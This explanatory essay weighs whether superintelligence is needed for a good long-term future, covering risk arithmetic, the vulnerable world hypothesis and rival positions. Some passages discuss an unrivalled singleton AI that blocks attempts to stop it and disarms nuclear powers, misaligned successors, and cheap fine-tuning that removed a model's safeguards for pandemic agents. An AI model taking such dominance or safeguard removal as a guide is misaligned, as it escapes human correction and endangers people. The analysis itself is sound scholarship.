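# Whether advanced AI is the only route to a good long-term future: the arguments and the replies

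## The claim, its parts and the main positions

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Much of the public argument about it concerns the danger of building it. Some philosophers and technologists, many of whom take that danger seriously, hold that never building it would also be a disaster, because humanity cannot secure a long and excellent future without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long held both views. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the risks, and a year later he told IBTimes UK that humanity's best possible future depends on machine intelligence and that "it would be a great tragedy if it were never developed". Among those who disagree that humanity needs superintelligence, some think the danger is too great at any date. Others think that superintelligence can wait,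 that dispersed or defensive technology would serve better, or that economic growth is itself the problem.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest people at almost everything, and he counted wisdom, social skill and creativity in science among the things it must excel at. He excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one thing. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community because they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect; nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example. This second exclusion matters here because such institutions already achieve what no individual could, and the claim is that they will not be enough for a good long-term future, however much they improve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower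 standard, meaning AI about as capable as humans across nearly all mental work.

### The four premises

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Without superintelligence, humanity's future is short or greatly limited.
2. Aligned superintelligence would remove most other dangers and open a far better future.
3. Nothing else would do both.
4. The chance of success is high enough to justify the attempt.
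5. Therefore humanity should build superintelligence, and never building it would be a disaster.

Premise 1 is a disjunction, and its two halves, a short future and a limited one, need different evidence. A short future would result from the risk of catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence accumulating year by year. A limited future might be safe and very long, with people living on Earth much as they do now until some natural disaster wipes them out. A critic has to rebut both halves, since either one is enough to make the premise true.

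In premise 2, an "aligned" AI system is one that reliably pursues the goals people intend it to have. Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and gave disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering as examples. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, goes further and argues that the safety half of the premise is true by definition, because an aligned superintelligence would not itself be a source of risk and, being superintelligent, would have the power to eliminate all the other sources. But superintelligence is defined by intellectual performance, which does not establish that it would have the power to stop, say, a war between two states that each own one. That is partly a political question. The definition of alignment also leaves open whose intentions the system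 serves.

Premise 3 must claim that no combination of other measures would deliver both safety and a far better future. If it ruled out only each measure on its own, a critic could combine good institutions for the safety with ordinary science for the improvement. This makes the premise a strong claim, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre rejects it. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes blocking the development of both AGI and superintelligence and building other things instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned of extinction for many years but would regret a future without superintelligence, grants some of Aguirre's point. He expects gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrowly focused AI to bring large medical gains without superintelligence. That concession covers only medicine, however, and leaves open whether the same means could keep a civilisation safe for a million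 years.

Premise 4 depends on the first two more than it may seem to. Let *S* be the value of a future with aligned superintelligence, *F* the value of what follows a failed attempt, *N* the value of a future in which nobody ever tries, and *p* the chance of success. If expected value is the right test, the attempt beats abstention when

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*, that is, when *p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

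If failure means extinction, and extinction has a value of zero, the threshold is *N* divided by *S*. Someone who thinks a future without superintelligence is worth a tenth of the best one should then accept any chance of success above 10%, while someone who thinks it is worth half should want a chance above 50%. So anyone persuaded that *N* is tiny already has most of the reason to accept premise 4. Failure could also be worse than extinction, which would raise the threshold. If its value is minus half of *S*, the 10% threshold rises to 40%.

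Some people will reject the expected-value test itself rather than the numbers used in it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families either. An expected-value calculation does not account for consent, so a reader who thinks consent is essential can accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion.

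### Necessity, sufficiency and urgency

Premises 1 and 3 together amount to the claim that superintelligence is necessary for humanity to have a long and excellent future. Premise 2 is the claim that aligned superintelligence would be sufficient. Neither these claims nor the conclusion include a date, so the further claim of urgency, that superintelligence should come soon, needs its own support.

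A person can be sure that a good long-term future requires superintelligence and still reject urgency. Suppose she gives an attempt today a 50% chance of success and an attempt in thirty years a 90% chance, because researchers will have learned how to align such systems by then. She also sees a 5% chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. Waiting then has a 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, chance of success, compared with 50% for going ahead now. Her conclusion depends on these figures. If thirty years of research raised the chance of success only to 52%, waiting would be slightly worse, at about 49%.

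In 2003 Bostrom recommended that humanity build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face that risk in any case. He thought it better to do so before other dangerous inventions arrive, because a superintelligence could help with those, while surviving them first would not remove the risk from superintelligence. Someone could accept this argument while believing that humanity doesn't need superintelligence, but not while believing that a lasting ban is possible.

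The woman in the example considered only whether humanity eventually reaches a good future. She gave no weight to the people who would die of old age while she waited, and whether she should have given them any depends on a dispute in ethics. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, the interests of people whose existence depends on our choices count too. A decision of this size would alter who meets whom and when they have children, so after a generation or two almost everyone alive would owe their existence to it. In practice, then, a person-affecting view of superintelligence covers little more than the people now living.

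For people alive today, a delay of thirty years may determine whether they die of old age. On an impersonal view, thirty years is a tiny part of a future that could last millions of years, so a small gain in safety can outweigh the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts the person-affecting view for the sake of analysis and favours building fairly soon. He notes that his earlier work had shown how very long delays could be best on the impersonal view. But the impersonal view also favours speed if the yearly danger from other causes is high enough.

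### What would count as a disaster, and what as an unambiguous good

The word "disaster" in the conclusion usually means an existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the vocabulary to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, includes unrecoverable collapse, in which the world loses civilisation for good, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form. From here on, "existential catastrophe" means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

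Never building superintelligence would not obviously be an existential catastrophe in this sense. A society that declines to build it, but could change its mind next century, has failed to use its potential but has not lost it. The answer depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, distinguishes definitions based on extinction alone, on the value that the future actually loses, on the loss of expected value, and on the loss of potential. Under the definition based on actual loss of value, ten thousand years of voluntary abstention followed by an asteroid strike could qualify, given premise 1. Under the definition based on loss of potential, abstention qualifies only once it has become irreversible. People who call a ban on superintelligence an existential catastrophe are therefore relying either on the value-based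 definition or on the prediction that a ban would never end.

The claim also has a positive part, that superintelligence would make the future unambiguously good, which requires much more than avoiding extinction. Humanity must first survive, and survival itself needs defining. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, separates four outcomes: extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. It counts only the last as survival. Many people would hesitate to call that outcome good, let alone unambiguously good.

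The second requirement is freedom from lasting tyranny, which alignment alone does not provide. A superintelligence that faithfully carries out the wishes of one ruler, or of the company that built it, is aligned by the definition above. Bostrom warned in 2003 that the makers might give the system the goal of serving a small group rather than people in general. The likely result is lock-in, where particular values, rulers or institutions become practically impossible to change.

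A future could pass both tests and still be good according to only one moral view. Bostrom called one such danger a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. An unambiguously good future would have to be good on many moral views. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, treat this as a problem separate from survival. Forethought's *Better Futures* considers two ways to solve it. People might agree about what is good after long reflection, or they might still disagree but trade, so that those who value an untouched Earth and those who value vast numbers of happy lives elsewhere each get most of what they want. Threats could undermine such trade, because a party that can credibly threaten what others value may extract concessions without offering anything good in return.

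A remark by Yudkowsky shows how far apart moral views can be. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement around AI safety, quotes it in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Yudkowsky said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy their existence, he would ultimately accept the trade. He added that this is not the choice people face. The trade is good on some impersonal views, but on a person-affecting view it is about the worst thing that could happen. Torres regards it as human extinction under another name.

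### Five positions

Bostrom now favors building AGI soon, followed by a brief pause before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom nonetheless classes Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, favors building superintelligence after a delay. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it offers as a recommendation and not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not think people can prevent it altogether.

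In a Truthdig essay, Torres calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence, arguing that nobody could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself, and that even a controllable superintelligence would lead to a world with no place for our species. The first argument challenges premise 4. The second challenges whether what premise 2 promises would be good, so it would stand even if the first were mistaken.

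Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that threaten people or concentrate power. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

The economic anthropologist Jason Hickel would shrink the economies of rich countries through degrowth, a planned reduction of their material and energy use combined with redistribution. He opposes growth in general rather than AI in particular, but his view conflicts with premise 1 because a degrowther may see success in an outcome that Bostrom would consider stagnation. Supporters of delay distance themselves from degrowth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. He wants to avoid the risks so that people can enjoy the growth.

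In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. They propose an indefinite pause, a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI with no fixed end, though many readers will take them to mean a permanent ban. On the book's companion website, Yudkowsky, writing for both authors, rejects "now or never" as a false dichotomy. He says they would consider it "a great tragedy", the phrase Bostrom used in 2015, if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. The two also sketch how the pause might end, with researchers of enhanced intelligence taking years or decades to solve alignment.

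Torres accuses them of hiding this from readers of the book. The charge has some force against the printed text but less against the authors themselves, since they state the view openly on the book's website. They are also frank that the coalition they want is temporary. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, invites people who dislike the plan for enhanced researchers to join in shutting down frontier AI development first and to argue about the rest afterwards. Torres could join that coalition today, but would leave it once somebody learned how to build superintelligence safely.

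## The argument that humanity stays in danger without superintelligence

According to Premise 1, the future without superintelligence will be either short or limited. The case for a short future starts from the distinction Bostrom drew between state risks and step risks in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from staying in a vulnerable condition, and it accumulates over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth within a thousand years than within ten. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the arrival of a new technology, and stops growing once the transition is over. The argument is that creating superintelligence is a step, and if it goes well, the new system can deal with the dangers that remain.

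Transition risk is the one-off risk of existential catastrophe from creating superintelligence. Background risk is the risk that builds up each year from every other cause. It is broader than Bostrom's state risk because it also includes inventions such as synthetic biology, which carry one-off risks of their own. Nobody knows how many such inventions are coming, or when, and the risks from a long, unpredictable series of them add up much like a steady yearly risk.

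Bostrom made this argument as early as 2003, using advanced nanotechnology as his example. Suppose that nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. If nanotechnology arrives first, humanity has to survive both, and the combined risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If superintelligence arrives first, the combined risk is only 10%, because a superintelligence that turns out well can make nanotechnology safe. This calculation uses the same risk for superintelligence in either order. But McAleese points out that rushing to build superintelligence first leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel or reverse the gain. In this example, humanity would be worse off if rushing raised the risk from superintelligence above 19%.

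By 2014 Bostrom was less inclined to hurry. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the chapter, reports that he thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI, and so faster computer hardware was probably bad because it brings the step closer. McAleese agrees that state risks are low, at only about 0.003% a year on Ord's estimates, and thinks that only the risks from other new technologies could justify haste. The argument for lasting danger therefore depends mostly on new technologies, with asteroids and volcanoes adding very little.

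### What a small yearly risk adds up to

If the background risk is a constant *a* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *a*)ᵗ. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of surviving a century. The chance falls to 50% after 693 years, 37% after a thousand, and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would need to keep the risk to about one in 1.4 million a year.

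These figures make the danger look inescapable because they assume that the risk stays constant. If the risk were instead 10% this century, 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after, and kept halving, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 81%. So compounding alone doesn't show that a civilisation without superintelligence is doomed. The argument also needs a reason to think that the risk will not fall fast enough.

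The 0.1% figure is disputed. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed it as the yearly extinction risk, but *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought it at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should average the chances of survival they imply. Over ten thousand years, Stern's rate leaves almost no chance and Ng's, at 0.01%, leaves 37%. The average is about 18%, the same as under a constant risk of 0.017% a year, and nearly all of it comes from the lower rate. So a modest credence in a low background risk is enough to make a long future a realistic possibility. The same essay quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving a full billion years.

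Another argument puts the background risk higher than Bostrom did. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei notes that astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars but no civilisation among them. Some stage between a newborn star and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely hard to pass, and that stage may lie ahead of us. A rogue superintelligence is unlikely to be the cause, because one that colonised the universe would itself be visible. So if the hard stage is ahead, the cause is probably something that strikes before superintelligence arrives. This is only weak support for a higher risk, because the hard stage may have been the origin of life, and a superintelligence could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

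### Right once, or right every time

In *P(doom | no AGI) > 0*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, hadad (2026) argues that humanity has to get AGI right only once, whereas a humanity that prevents AGI must handle every other danger correctly, without AGI's help, every time, forever. The title means that the probability of catastrophe is above zero even if nobody builds AGI. The post grants that AGI is by far the most likely thing to kill everyone in the near term. It is aimed at people who put the chance of catastrophe from AGI between 5% and 95% and treat not building AGI as safe.

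The effect of that mistake is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the chance that somebody builds AGI, *d* the chance of doom if they do, and *b* the chance of doom if they don't. The total risk is *q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *b*, so lowering *q* by ten percentage points reduces the risk by 0.1 × (*d* − *b*). If *d* is 30%, the reduction is three percentage points when *b* is zero but only one when *b* is 20%. Efforts to make AGI safer lower *d* instead, and their value does not depend on *b*. This is why hadad wants readers to shift some of their support from stopping AGI to making it safe, and adds that a successful stop might be hard to reverse.

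The post's conclusion is more modest than the word "forever" suggests. If other dangers continued at a constant rate forever, *b* would be 100%. Stopping AGI could then only postpone the end, and even someone who gave AGI a 95% chance of killing everyone should build it if ultimate survival were all that mattered. But hadad accepts that people above 95% may reasonably choose to stop, which implies either that the centuries in between are worth having or that *b* is well below 100%.

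The post's main example is mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and cause mass extinction. The post forecasts that researchers will learn to make such organisms within ten to twenty years, and that a lone attacker, a terrorist group or a rogue state will release one about five years later. The history of mirror life so far gives some support to each side. Many of the scientists who had been working towards it published a warning in *Science* in 2024 and abandoned the work, so people saw the danger in advance and acted on it without superintelligence. But their decision does not bind anyone else, and every laboratory that later acquires the skill would also have to refrain.

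Nuclear war fits the argument less well. hadad concedes that a nuclear exchange would probably not be an existential catastrophe by itself, though it could leave civilisation much more exposed to the next danger. Few people can start a nuclear war, either. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb. The scarcity of fissile material has probably stopped amateurs from making one. Nielsen thinks a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers may be able to avoid using the weapons, but a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors would not.

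For engineered pathogens the number of capable people is the main worry. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, offers a formula for it. If *N* people can each end civilisation, and each has an independent chance *P* of doing so in any year, the median remaining lifetime of civilisation in years is

ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)).

With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years. With 30,000, it is 23 years. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, then counts about 180,000 people who wrote five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them had the ability, the median would be 3.8 years.

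That last figure is hard to reconcile with what has happened. On those assumptions, civilisation had only about a one-in-seven chance of lasting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026. It did last, which suggests that far fewer people are able to do such a thing than assumed, or that they are far less willing. Only survivors can make this check, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the formula shows what "every time" means in practice. Halving the number of capable people, or their willingness, doubles the expected wait, while cheaper biotechnology shortens it by making more people capable.

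Few people are willing to cause a catastrophe, but some are. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists. Its leaders moved from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one with chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people but fell far short of what they intended. The cult had money, recruits and motive, but mainly lacked the competence that Nielsen expects advanced AI to supply.

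### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* generalises from such examples to the claim that some discovery within humanity's reach would almost inevitably devastate civilisation under anything like present conditions. Nielsen considers a more extreme version, in which the discovery is a "recipe for ruin" that is cheap and easy to make and use, whereas in Bostrom's version it may be expensive and difficult. Bostrom also allows that civilisation could avoid devastation through what McAleese summarises as universal surveillance or much better global coordination.

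Nobody has found a recipe for ruin, and Nielsen says the evidence does not settle whether one exists. He thinks one probably does, but an acquaintance he respects thinks it extremely unlikely. Sceptics often feel that immense destruction must take immense effort, because results are usually in proportion to effort. Nielsen's counterexample is fire. One person can start a fire for nothing and do billions of dollars of damage, and in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion. The example shows that great destruction can take little effort, but it equally shows that a society can live with such a danger for thousands of years by building defences into almost everything it makes. Critics of the necessity claim hope to do more or less the same with other dangers.

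If the hypothesis is true, it explains why risk should not fall by itself, which the compounding argument did not explain. Research continues, each discovery might be the fatal one, and past survival offers little reassurance about discoveries that nobody has made yet. But the hypothesis is a reason to build superintelligence only if superintelligence could take the world out of its vulnerable condition.

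### How an aligned superintelligence could lower the risk

Better forecasting is the least dramatic possibility. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out which policies lead to which results. Human experts can be wrong. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. But a forecast protects people only if they act on it. Human scientists forecast the danger of mirror life unaided, and the hard part will be getting everybody to comply.

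A superintelligence could also design defences: vaccines and detectors against new pathogens, or a way to deflect an asteroid. This assumes that more intelligence helps defenders more than attackers, which Sotos gives reasons to doubt in biology. A microbe can spread before anyone has made and distributed a countermeasure. Repairing a living body takes deeper understanding than damaging it, and a vaccine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. Sotos also notes that a hostile superintelligence with a brilliant plan may still have to wait for physical things, such as billions of doses of something. The same is true of a friendly one trying to vaccinate the world. Some defences are also dangerous themselves, because a device that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it.

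Enforcement by a singleton would change the situation more deeply. A singleton is a single decision-making body, human or AI, that can settle the world's main coordination problems. It could stop an arms race or enforce a ban on mirror life in every laboratory. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to block any attempt to stop it. He thought it could soon develop weaponry "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". For this to work, one system would have to get far enough ahead of all the others, and the nuclear powers would have to let it. A government that expected a rival's AI to disarm it would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, which could start the war that the singleton was meant to prevent. The singleton would also have to stay benevolent, since nobody would be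 able to correct it. And because a singleton may be human, this mechanism does not by itself establish that the enforcer has to be superintelligent.

Superintelligence could also speed up settlement beyond Earth, so that no single disaster would reach everyone. This protection depends on the disasters being independent. If ten settlements each had a separate 10% chance of destruction in a given century, they would almost never all be destroyed in the same century. But if there were also a 1% chance per century of something that destroys all ten, such as a hostile AI, the risk to humanity would be at least 1% a century. Thorstad (2022) makes a similar argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that settlement would greatly reduce natural risks and help with a few human-made ones such as climate change, but people who think humanity is in great danger mostly worry about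 engineered pathogens and misaligned AI.

Sotos rejects the idea of a protective superintelligence. In a footnote he calls it a literal *deus ex machina* and "the pinnacle of hubris". The charge of hubris doesn't settle whether the plan would work, but his argument about timing is better. A superintelligence excels in every field, so software that excels in biology alone should arrive before it or with it. If so, the danger from engineered pathogens comes before the protector, and people have to get through the interval with ordinary precautions. This doesn't refute the claim that superintelligence is needed in the long run, but it does mean that humanity must be able to manage some of the worst dangers without it, at least for a while.

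### Whether the time of perils ends

David Thorstad, a philosopher, grants that humanity may face a high risk of extinction and asks what follows for the value of reducing it. He uses a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence is worth the same amount *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

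*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

The whole future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% a century. The yearly risk of 0.1% used in the survival arithmetic above comes to about 9.5% a century, which makes the future worth nine and a half centuries.

Now suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, after which it faces the same future as before. The gain is *v*, the value of one century, whether *r* is 20% or 0.1%. In this model, a more dangerous world doesn't make safety work more valuable, as most people would expect it to, because those who survive this century still face the dangers of the next.

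Advocates of superintelligence often assume that success would secure an enormous future, which is why the calculation for premise 4 required so low a chance of success. If background risk stays at 20% a century afterwards, the future that success secures has an expected value of about four centuries like this one. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts ignoring background risk among the errors that inflate the value of preventing any one catastrophe. An advocate can reply that later centuries will be worth more than this one, and such growth does raise the value of success. But even if the *n*th century from now is worth *n*² times the present one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5*v*.

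Reducing existential risk can still have astronomical value if humanity is living through a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the coming period. For this to work, the perils have to end soon and the later risk has to be tiny. Thorstad models this with *N* dangerous centuries at 20% risk each, followed by a permanently much lower risk. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% a century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160*v*. If they last ten centuries, it is worth 27*v*, and if they last fifty, about 0.1*v*. The later risk matters just as much. With two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 1% a century, the same cut is worth only 1.6*v*.

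Thorstad doubts that the risk to humanity will fall. People think the present is dangerous because technology has become powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still, which suggests that risk should rise. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, examines the usual reasons for expecting the opposite. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail and tests it on one virtue, unity. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so if all countries merged into one, the population whose safety each government cares about would grow by a factor of less than seven. For a country with 5% of the world's people, the factor would be only twenty. The argument requires risk to fall by a factor that is orders of magnitude larger.

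Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In the model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so under certain conditions the best policy shifts enough labour and research into safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can create dangers of its own. He also objects that governments don't allocate resources in the best way, since each country suffers only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and would like others to pay for prevention.

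If these criticisms are right, fewer things could end the time of perils, but superintelligence is still one of them. Thorstad says in a footnote that he will not address the argument that AI could end the perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, because it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. His own formulas show how much this would matter. Lowering the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century gains *f* / (1 − *f*) × *v* / *r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the starting risk per century. At a starting risk of 20%, a permanent cut of 10% is worth five-ninths of a century, a cut of 90% is worth 45 centuries, and a cut of 99.9% is worth almost 5,000. Thorstad remarks that removing existential risk for all time would have infinite value. Aligned superintelligence is at least an attempt to do that, though he says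 he knows of no proposal that could.

Whether superintelligence is a good enough reason to expect safety depends on how it would reduce the risk. Cutting the risk from 20% a century to 0.01% means dividing it by 2,000. Better forecasts and vaccines would reduce risk incrementally, and the same superintelligence would also speed up the discovery of new dangers. Space settlement would leave the human-made risks mostly in place. Only a singleton could plausibly reduce the risk so steeply and then keep it down, because it could stop people from using a dangerous discovery at all. The survival argument for superintelligence is therefore largely an argument for a singleton, and is open to every doubt about whether one will emerge and whether it would govern well. Rejecting the other routes also doesn't prove that this one works, because the time of perils may not end.

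### Nielsen's objection and the reply

Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever holds it, and that aligning the system does not remove that power. A deep understanding of nature yields both cures and weapons. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine, materials and computing, but also to nuclear weapons. An aligned superintelligence may refuse to help a murderous cult, but armies, intelligence agencies and groups that dislike restrictions will also be able to use the methods that built it. Removing restrictions can also be cheap. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

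He argues that alignment work can add to the danger because it makes AI products more attractive and so brings superintelligence closer. He compares safe superintelligence to fire safety, which takes much more than safe matches because buildings, materials and laws also have to change. In his view, unless one organisation with an aligned superintelligence rises to "totalitarian dominance", others will build their own, and the systems' intentions will conflict.

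Defenders of alignment reply that an aligned superintelligence is the only stable defence available. They argue that the measures Nielsen prefers, such as stronger institutions and defensive technology, are imperfect, and that if a recipe for ruin exists, even a defence that works 99% of the time will eventually fail. An aligned superintelligence could in principle watch for dangerous discoveries, decline to make them itself, and prevent others from using them, more reliably than any human institution has managed.

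This is a good reply to the claim that alignment is beside the point. If there is going to be a singleton, its goals matter more than anything else. Nielsen's colleague Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this point to him, and Nielsen answered that alignment would then be a subsidiary goal that companies will fund anyway. He also suspects that alignment work has made a singleton less likely while speeding progress towards one. He may be right about funding, but that is a claim about where the next researcher should work, and it doesn't refute the defenders' main point.

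However, the stable defence in this reply is an authority that no government or company could resist, so the reply involves the dominance that Nielsen offered as the alternative to conflict. Weaker versions, in which a superintelligence only advises governments or several aligned systems serve different countries, avoid this dominance but lose the stability. Governments can ignore an adviser, and a rival system can help somebody build what the first refused to build.

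### Whether superintelligence has to go right only once

hadad's contrast between one test and endless tests has the same problem. Getting superintelligence right once is enough only if the first success prevents every later failure. McAleese makes a similar assumption when he suggests that the first aligned superintelligence could become a singleton, and that a misaligned system created later would then probably pose little risk.

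Without a singleton, each new superintelligence is another test of alignment. Suppose that every new generation, from any developer, has a 2% chance of a fatal alignment failure. After 35 such systems, the chance of having avoided disaster is just under half. Nielsen expects that once somebody can build a superintelligence at great expense, others will later be able to build one cheaply. McAleese describes the worst case, in which anyone can make one on a personal computer, and says that state risk could then be very high; the danger would have become permanent instead of one-off. Aligned systems might well help police this world, so the 2% could fall over time, but the claim that humanity faces the test only once would still be false.

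The problem arises even without rivals, because a superintelligence may build successors. Bostrom expected superintelligence to lead to more advanced superintelligence, and in 2003 he argued that a friendly system would stay friendly. He reasoned that an agent whose top goal is X will not turn itself into one that wants Y, because that would make X less likely. He limited the argument to systems with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and recommended building them that way. Even for those systems, the argument shows only that a superintelligence would want its successor to share its goals. It may fail to achieve this, just as human developers may fail with the first superintelligence. It would presumably be better at the task than they are, but its successor would also be harder to understand.

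Humanity may also go through more than one transition. *Superintelligence 27* considers a future in which people learn to copy human brains into computers before machine superintelligence arrives. On this account, brain emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but it is unclear whether the two transitions together are safer than one.

Rivals are also a problem for permanent abstention. If humanity decides never to build superintelligence, it has to enforce that decision for as long as anyone has the means to break it, presumably with some surveillance of computing. As hardware and methods improve, more people will have the means. Enforcement is then one more thing humanity has to get right every time, so misaligned superintelligence remains a danger even after the decision. The thought experiment in hadad's post sets this difficulty aside by supposing that humanity has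 somehow stopped people from building AGI in their basements. Dropping that assumption strengthens the argument against permanent abstention, but it doesn't support the claim that an attempt to build superintelligence would have to succeed only once.

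## The argument that a future without superintelligence wastes humanity's potential

The other half of premise 1 could be true even if humanity faced no unusual danger. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, argue that a safe future without superintelligence would still be a disaster because humanity would leave almost all of its potential unused. They think most of the value humanity could create lies in a technologically mature civilisation, one that has settled other star systems, mastered biology and secured itself against natural disasters. In their view, people probably cannot build one unaided, because the science might take millennia and governing societies across interstellar distances would almost certainly require autonomous machines. They conclude that a world without advanced AI would end in stagnation, a lasting halt or near-halt in technological and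 economic progress, and that permanent stagnation would lose nearly as much value as extinction.

The last step compares two futures. In the first, a misaligned AI kills everyone this century, and the future is worth nothing. In the second, people decide that AI is too dangerous to develop. They live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people live today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes them out. The second future is far better than nothing, but if it achieves only a billionth of what humanity could have achieved, it looks almost as bad as extinction when compared with a future that achieves half.

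Even if every step of the argument is correct, it supports advanced AI more clearly than superintelligence. A self-replicating probe has to operate without instructions from Earth, which doesn't require it to surpass the best human minds in every field.

### What a delay costs

The stagnant future may be worth less than a billionth of the settled one. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every century of delay in settling them would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion a second. The 100,000 years on Earth, with ten billion people at a time living for a century each, also come to ten trillion lives. By this count, the stagnant future is worth no more than a second of the settled one. Bostrom's less cautious estimate, which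 assumes that computers can run human minds, puts the loss at 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, since cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them late loses only a tiny share of the total value, while never settling them loses all of it. If a settled civilisation would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of its value, whereas raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% adds 2% to its expected value. Speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, because people alive now can enjoy a settled galaxy only if technology keeps them alive until then.

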